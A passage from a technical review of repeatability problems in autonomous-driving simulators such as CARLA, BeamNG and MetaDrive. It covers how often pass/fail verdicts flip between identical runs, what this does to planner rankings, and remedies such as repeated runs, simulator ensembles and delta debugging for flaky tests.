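| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ± 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | ± 1.0 |

Running new scenes is a better use of computing time than running new seeds when estimating an average. Ten times as many runs of the same 1,000 scenes narrow the interval only from 1.4 to 1.0 points. Extra seeds are much more useful for finding weaknesses, since a single run misses half of the risky scenes and ten runs miss about one in a thousand. They also make sense when a tester has few scenes, as with interPlan, which has 80.

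The time needed to run several seeds per scene depends heavily on the simulator. Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench on PufferDrive, which simulates steps about 9,000 times as fast as nuPlan. Running ten seeds per scene is manageable there, but in nuPlan testing might take ten days instead of one.

Some benchmarks put the randomness into the scenarios instead. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which tests whether planners obey traffic signs, turns each of its 2,900 maps into ten scenarios by varying the starting lane, route length, initial speed, traffic density and IDM parameters. It draws the last three from distributions estimated from nuPlan's recordings. This covers many kinds of driver without randomness during the run. But an IDM driver keeps its parameters until the scenario ends, so the traffic never includes a driver who starts to yield and then stops yielding.

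Other tests repeat runs only for planners whose results can vary between runs. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tests planners on 100 scenes per simulator, before and after editing the scenes to make them more dangerous. The two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, drive each scene four times, and a deterministic planner drives it once. The deterministic planner failed in 1% of the original scenes and 8% of the edited ones. Resampling whole scenes gives an interval of 2 to 12 points for that 7-point increase.

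## What non-deterministic simulators do to results

Unlike BARK, CARLA runs on a game engine, the Unreal Engine, which its programmers optimised for drawing games quickly and smoothly. A player won't notice if a car stops 20 cm further along the road than it did last time, but in a merge that distance can be the difference between a near miss and a collision. The same planner may therefore pass a test on one run and fail it on the next, although nothing in the test has changed. Software engineers call such a test flaky.

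### Where the unplanned randomness comes from

A game engine repeats a loop that reads the inputs, updates the physics and draws the picture. Chance and colleagues reviewed how two runs of this loop can diverge even with the same random seed.

Games often use a variable time step, advancing the physics by however long the last frame took, so a slow computer takes longer steps. Suppose a car brakes from 15 m/s at 4 m/s², and at each step the simulator moves the car at its current speed and then lowers the speed. The car overshoots the correct stopping point by 12.5 cm with steps of 1/60 of a second and by 37.5 cm with steps of 1/20 of a second. A tester can remove this source of variation by using a fixed time step.

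Thread scheduling can make a simulator's results vary even with a fixed time step. The operating system decides which of the simulator's threads runs next, and it may pick at random among threads of equal priority. Graphics processors do many calculations at once, and the order in which they finish can change from run to run. Other programs on the same computer increase the variation by competing for the processors. Chance and colleagues found that giving the simulator priority over those programs reduced the variation but did not remove it.

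Collisions can also make repeated runs diverge. When two objects touch, the engine starts extra contact calculations, and a tiny difference in the angle of contact can send a car in another direction.

Floating-point rounding is repeatable when the order of calculation stays the same, so it makes results vary between runs only if something else, such as thread scheduling, changes that order. A later collision can then turn a difference in the last digit into one of centimetres. Researchers often blame rounding for non-determinism, and Osikowicz and colleagues list it as a possible cause.

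Fixed seeds don't guarantee repeatability on graphics processors either. *GPUSimBench* (2026) describes a collision test with fixed seeds and no programmed randomness. In two robotics simulators, Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, parallel copies of the scene ended differently, but repeating the whole run gave the same overall distribution of outcomes. In other simulators, the copies within a run agreed but separate runs differed. A tester who only runs ten copies in parallel could therefore miss differences between runs, or expect them where the overall distribution stays the same.

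The vehicle's own software can also make results vary between runs. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 runs of a motion-control simulation with the same setup that gave different results even without sensor noise. The simulation's components did not wait for each other's messages, so computing time affected the outcome. The controller's optimisation routine was also non-deterministic.

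### Six scenarios, 1,000 times each

Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA 0.9.6 with a fixed time step of 0.05 seconds. Cars and pedestrians followed set routes at a T-junction, with no planner involved. They ran six scenarios 1,000 times each while other programs loaded the processors by 0 to 95%. They then calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the runs at 0.1-second intervals. The table gives the largest value in each scenario.

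| Scenario | All runs | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | almost 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The cars' positions varied by more than the permitted 1 cm at every load after a collision, but only above about 75% load without one. The 59 cm figure is a standard deviation, so individual runs can differ by more than that.

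A collision also affected the path of a car that was not involved in it. In the scenario with the 59 cm figure, one car hit the pedestrian after about six seconds, and the other car's path began to vary about five seconds later. A tester who checked only the road users in the crash would have missed this.

Rare deviations are also easy to miss. In an early check, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, ten reruns would all agree 97% of the time and a hundred would 74% of the time, so ten matching runs are weak evidence that a simulator is deterministic.

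### Tests whose verdict flips

A few centimetres matter to a benchmark only if they change a test's result. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often this happens in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested three driving systems in CARLA and a fourth, in two settings, in BeamNG, another widely used simulator. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of these five set-ups, except the one with Transfuser, which is slow and got 100. They ran every test ten times, fixing the random seeds where the simulators allowed it.

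Each run passed or failed on up to four requirements. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some of the ten runs and failed in others.

| Set-up | Keeping to the lane | Distance from other cars | Distance from fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
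| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, town map | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, single-lane road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

The two BeamNG set-ups use the same simulator and driver. Fewer than 1% of the lane-keeping verdicts flipped on an empty single-lane road, but two-thirds flipped on a map with a junction and other cars. A simulator's flakiness on simple scenes is therefore a poor guide to its flakiness in traffic.

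Amini and colleagues attribute Transfuser's 40% to its design. A single neural network turns sensor data straight into driving commands, so a small change in a camera image can alter the car's path. Pylot has several networks and a separate conventional controller, which may smooth out such differences. This explanation is plausible, but they did not trace the causes of flakiness. Planners that receive exact positions instead of images, as in nuPlan, are not affected by small changes in camera images.

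Some flips between pass and fail also come from the threshold. A run failed the distance requirement if the gap to another car fell below 0.5 m. A car whose smallest gap is 0.51 m in one run and 0.49 m in the next therefore passes and then fails, even though it drove almost identically.

Discarding the runs that look odd would leave most of the varying runs in the results, because most of them look normal. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests from CARLA and classed 28 as ordinary driving with small differences. In nine of those 28, the ego vehicle hit other vehicles in some runs and not in others. In eight other tests, the ego vehicle suddenly began to turn in circles. Only one test contained something physically impossible, streets that disappeared from under the car.

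### One junction, four endings

Osikowicz and colleagues (2025) tested TransFuser++, a later driving system of the same family, in CARLA 0.9.10.1. They cut the 25 long routes of CARLA's official benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times. They fixed the driving system's weights and controlled its randomness, so they attribute any differences between runs to the simulator. They counted a scenario as flaky if the number of infractions of any type, such as collisions or red-light violations, differed between runs. Forty scenarios (31.3%) were flaky, whereas none of the 200 MetaDrive scenes varied.

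In one CARLA scenario, the ego vehicle approaches a four-way stop and meets a red car. The ten runs ended in four ways:

- The two cars blocked each other and neither could move.
- The ego vehicle crossed safely.
- The ego vehicle tried to cross and hit the red car.
- The cars blocked each other until the ego vehicle pushed through and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that small differences in the cars' positions caused these different outcomes. Judged on a single run, the same driving system could have looked safe, timid or reckless.

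A scenario can be flaky because of faulty measurement, even when the driving is the same in every run. In the most variable scenario, a software bug let the ego vehicle drive through a street barrier every time, but CARLA's collision sensor counted between zero and five collisions. Among the flaky scenarios, the number of collisions with other vehicles had an average standard deviation of 0.30, compared with less than 0.1 for every other type of infraction.

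### Newer versions of CARLA

CARLA 0.9.11, which came after versions 0.9.6 and 0.9.10.1, introduced a deterministic mode for the module that drives the surrounding traffic (*What better way to round off the year*, 2020). The user gives the module a seed and runs both it and the simulated world in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the user's program at each step. Amini and colleagues still found flaky tests when they used the deterministic mode.

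In a follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested TransFuser++ in CARLA 0.9.15 on the 220 scenarios of Bench2Drive, each a route about 150 m long with one dangerous event. They ran each scenario ten times, and in 96 scenarios (43.6%) the infractions varied between runs. The increase from the earlier 31.3% doesn't show that CARLA has become less repeatable, because the routes and the version of the driving system were different, and the new list of infractions included driving too slowly, which varied more than any other.

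Osikowicz and colleagues also compared the sensor data and driving commands from two runs of each scenario, step by step. All 220 pairs diverged, 217 of them within the first three sensor readings, which span a tenth of a second. CARLA therefore seems to introduce most of the variation while setting up the scene, and fixing that stage could make its runs much more repeatable.

The similarity score for the two runs fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds. The score exaggerates the difference between the runs because it multiplies together the similarities of all readings and commands so far. Twelve seconds contain 480 readings and commands, so even an average similarity of 99.5% brings the score down to 9%. In 124 of the 220 scenarios, all ten runs had the same infractions despite the divergence.

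The follow-up also found 3 flaky scenarios out of 1,000 in MetaDrive. This is compatible with the earlier result of none in 200, because at a rate of 0.3%, about 55% of 200-scenario sets would contain no flaky scenarios.

Bulat and colleagues report the same problem in their 2026 tests. They ran one CARLA scene five times with the same seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, which agrees with what Chance and colleagues found about collisions in 2021. Osikowicz and colleagues instead found divergence from the start, possibly because they compared camera images and laser scans, which may vary before any car's path does.

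A tester can't use the older studies to predict how many centimetres of variation a current version of CARLA will produce. The studies' finding that collisions set off variation still seems to hold, and rerunning a scene many times before trusting the result still seems justified.

### What this does to a ranking

Suppose two planners each drive the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios once and are ranked by the share they pass. In a bad case, each of the 96 flaky scenarios is a coin toss between pass and fail. Simulator randomness alone then gives each planner's pass rate a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points, and the difference between the two rates an interval of about ±6.2 points. Running each scenario three times would narrow the interval for the difference to ±3.6 points. A ten-point lead would exceed this noise, but a two-point lead would mean very little. The real variation is probably smaller,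 because many flaky scenarios vary between runs only in the number of infractions.

This random variation doesn't favour either planner if it affects both equally. So Amini and colleagues think that earlier comparisons of testing methods still hold where researchers repeated the runs and compared them statistically, although the absolute numbers of failures may be inaccurate.

In CARLA, the variation between runs may differ from planner to planner. Collisions increase it, so a planner that crashes often may get noisier scores than a careful one. A planner with a large neural network also puts more load on the computer that runs the simulator, and CARLA varied more under heavy load. The variation is therefore worth measuring separately for each planner.

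Scene-by-scene comparisons suffer more than averages, since a rerun of the four-way stop could turn a crash into a safe crossing.

### Remedies and their price

Repeating every run is the most general remedy and the slowest. In the study by Amini and colleagues, one run with Pylot took 5.6 minutes on average, so running 1,000 tests ten times each would take 39 days if done one after another. Transfuser needed 12 minutes per run, and they dropped it from their later experiments because it took too long. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a sample of scenes first and adding runs where the results vary. For example, if ten runs of a scene give seven different results, the tester should consider running it at least 14 times.

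The analysis should also allow for variation between runs. Bulat and colleagues treat each run as one random draw, pool the runs of each scene variant, and resample them to get an interval. Simulator noise then widens the interval.

Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which tests are flaky, so that fewer tests need rerunning. Using a test's settings and a single run, the best classifiers reached F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, of 0.82 to 0.96. A search for failures that reran only the tests flagged as flaky needed 3,600 to 4,400 simulations instead of 10,000, although the failures it found were somewhat less severe. But each combination of simulator and driving system needs its own classifier, and the researchers trained theirs on 1,000 tests with ten runs each. The approach is therefore worthwhile only if a team will use the same set-up repeatedly.

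Chance and colleagues recommend ending each run at the first collision. In nuPlan this would have little effect on the score, because an at-fault collision with another road user already reduces it to zero. In CARLA, scoring continues after a collision, so stopping there would change what the benchmark measures. The tester would also not see whether the car would have stopped or gone on to hit someone else. And ending the run early can't remove differences between runs that arise while the simulator sets up the scene.

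They also advise keeping the computer's load below 75%, or below 50% for stricter work. This leaves the computer partly idle and means fewer simulations can run at a time. Tying the simulator to a single processor core improved repeatability by only about 2%, and in an earlier experiment Unreal's own determinism settings made no significant difference.

A tester could switch to a more repeatable simulator such as MetaDrive, but its scenes in these studies had no pedestrians or cyclists and few fixed objects.

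Another approach is to trust only failures that occur in several simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which a lane-keeping system fails, running each road in two simulators at once and favouring roads on which both gave similar, bad results. They counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all three simulators in the study. On average, 70% of the failures found this way were valid, compared with 47% when they searched in one simulator and 65% when they searched in two separately and merged the results.

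The method needs at least two simulators that can run the same scene with the same driving system. Sorokin and colleagues reduced the computation with a model that predicts when the simulators will disagree, so that the search can skip those roads. Their tests contained a road and one car. In a merge, two simulators may disagree because their traffic models behave differently, and discarding those cases could hide real weaknesses of the planner. Agreement doesn't prove that a weakness is real either, since two simulators can share an unrealistic assumption.

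Debugging is harder still, because a developer who reruns a failure may not see it again. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted delta debugging, a method that shortens a failing test by cutting parts away and keeping each cut after which the test still fails. In a flaky simulator, one run can't show whether a cut preserved the failure. Their basic version therefore works as follows:

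1. It runs the original test many times and groups the failures by type.
2. It picks one type, usually the most frequent, and removes everything that happens after that failure.
3. It cuts the remaining test in half and runs the shorter version many times.
4. It keeps the cut if the same type of failure still occurs often enough and with similar characteristics. Otherwise it restores part of what it removed and tries a smaller cut.

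Running every candidate many times is too slow for long simulations. A faster version accepts cuts provisionally, runs the full statistical check only when necessary, and goes back if the check fails. Another version also looks for calm moments in the simulation where the shortened test can start.

Valle and colleagues shortened failing tests for a lift-dispatching system, a small rover and a robot arm, but not for cars. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because the cuts removed events that had added random variation. For a planner that crashes while merging 40 seconds into a route, the equivalent would be to start the scene a few seconds before the crash, so that the developer could reproduce it more often while looking for its cause. The crash rate in the shortened scene would not estimate the rate on the full route, because the method keeps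 the conditions under which the planner crashes.
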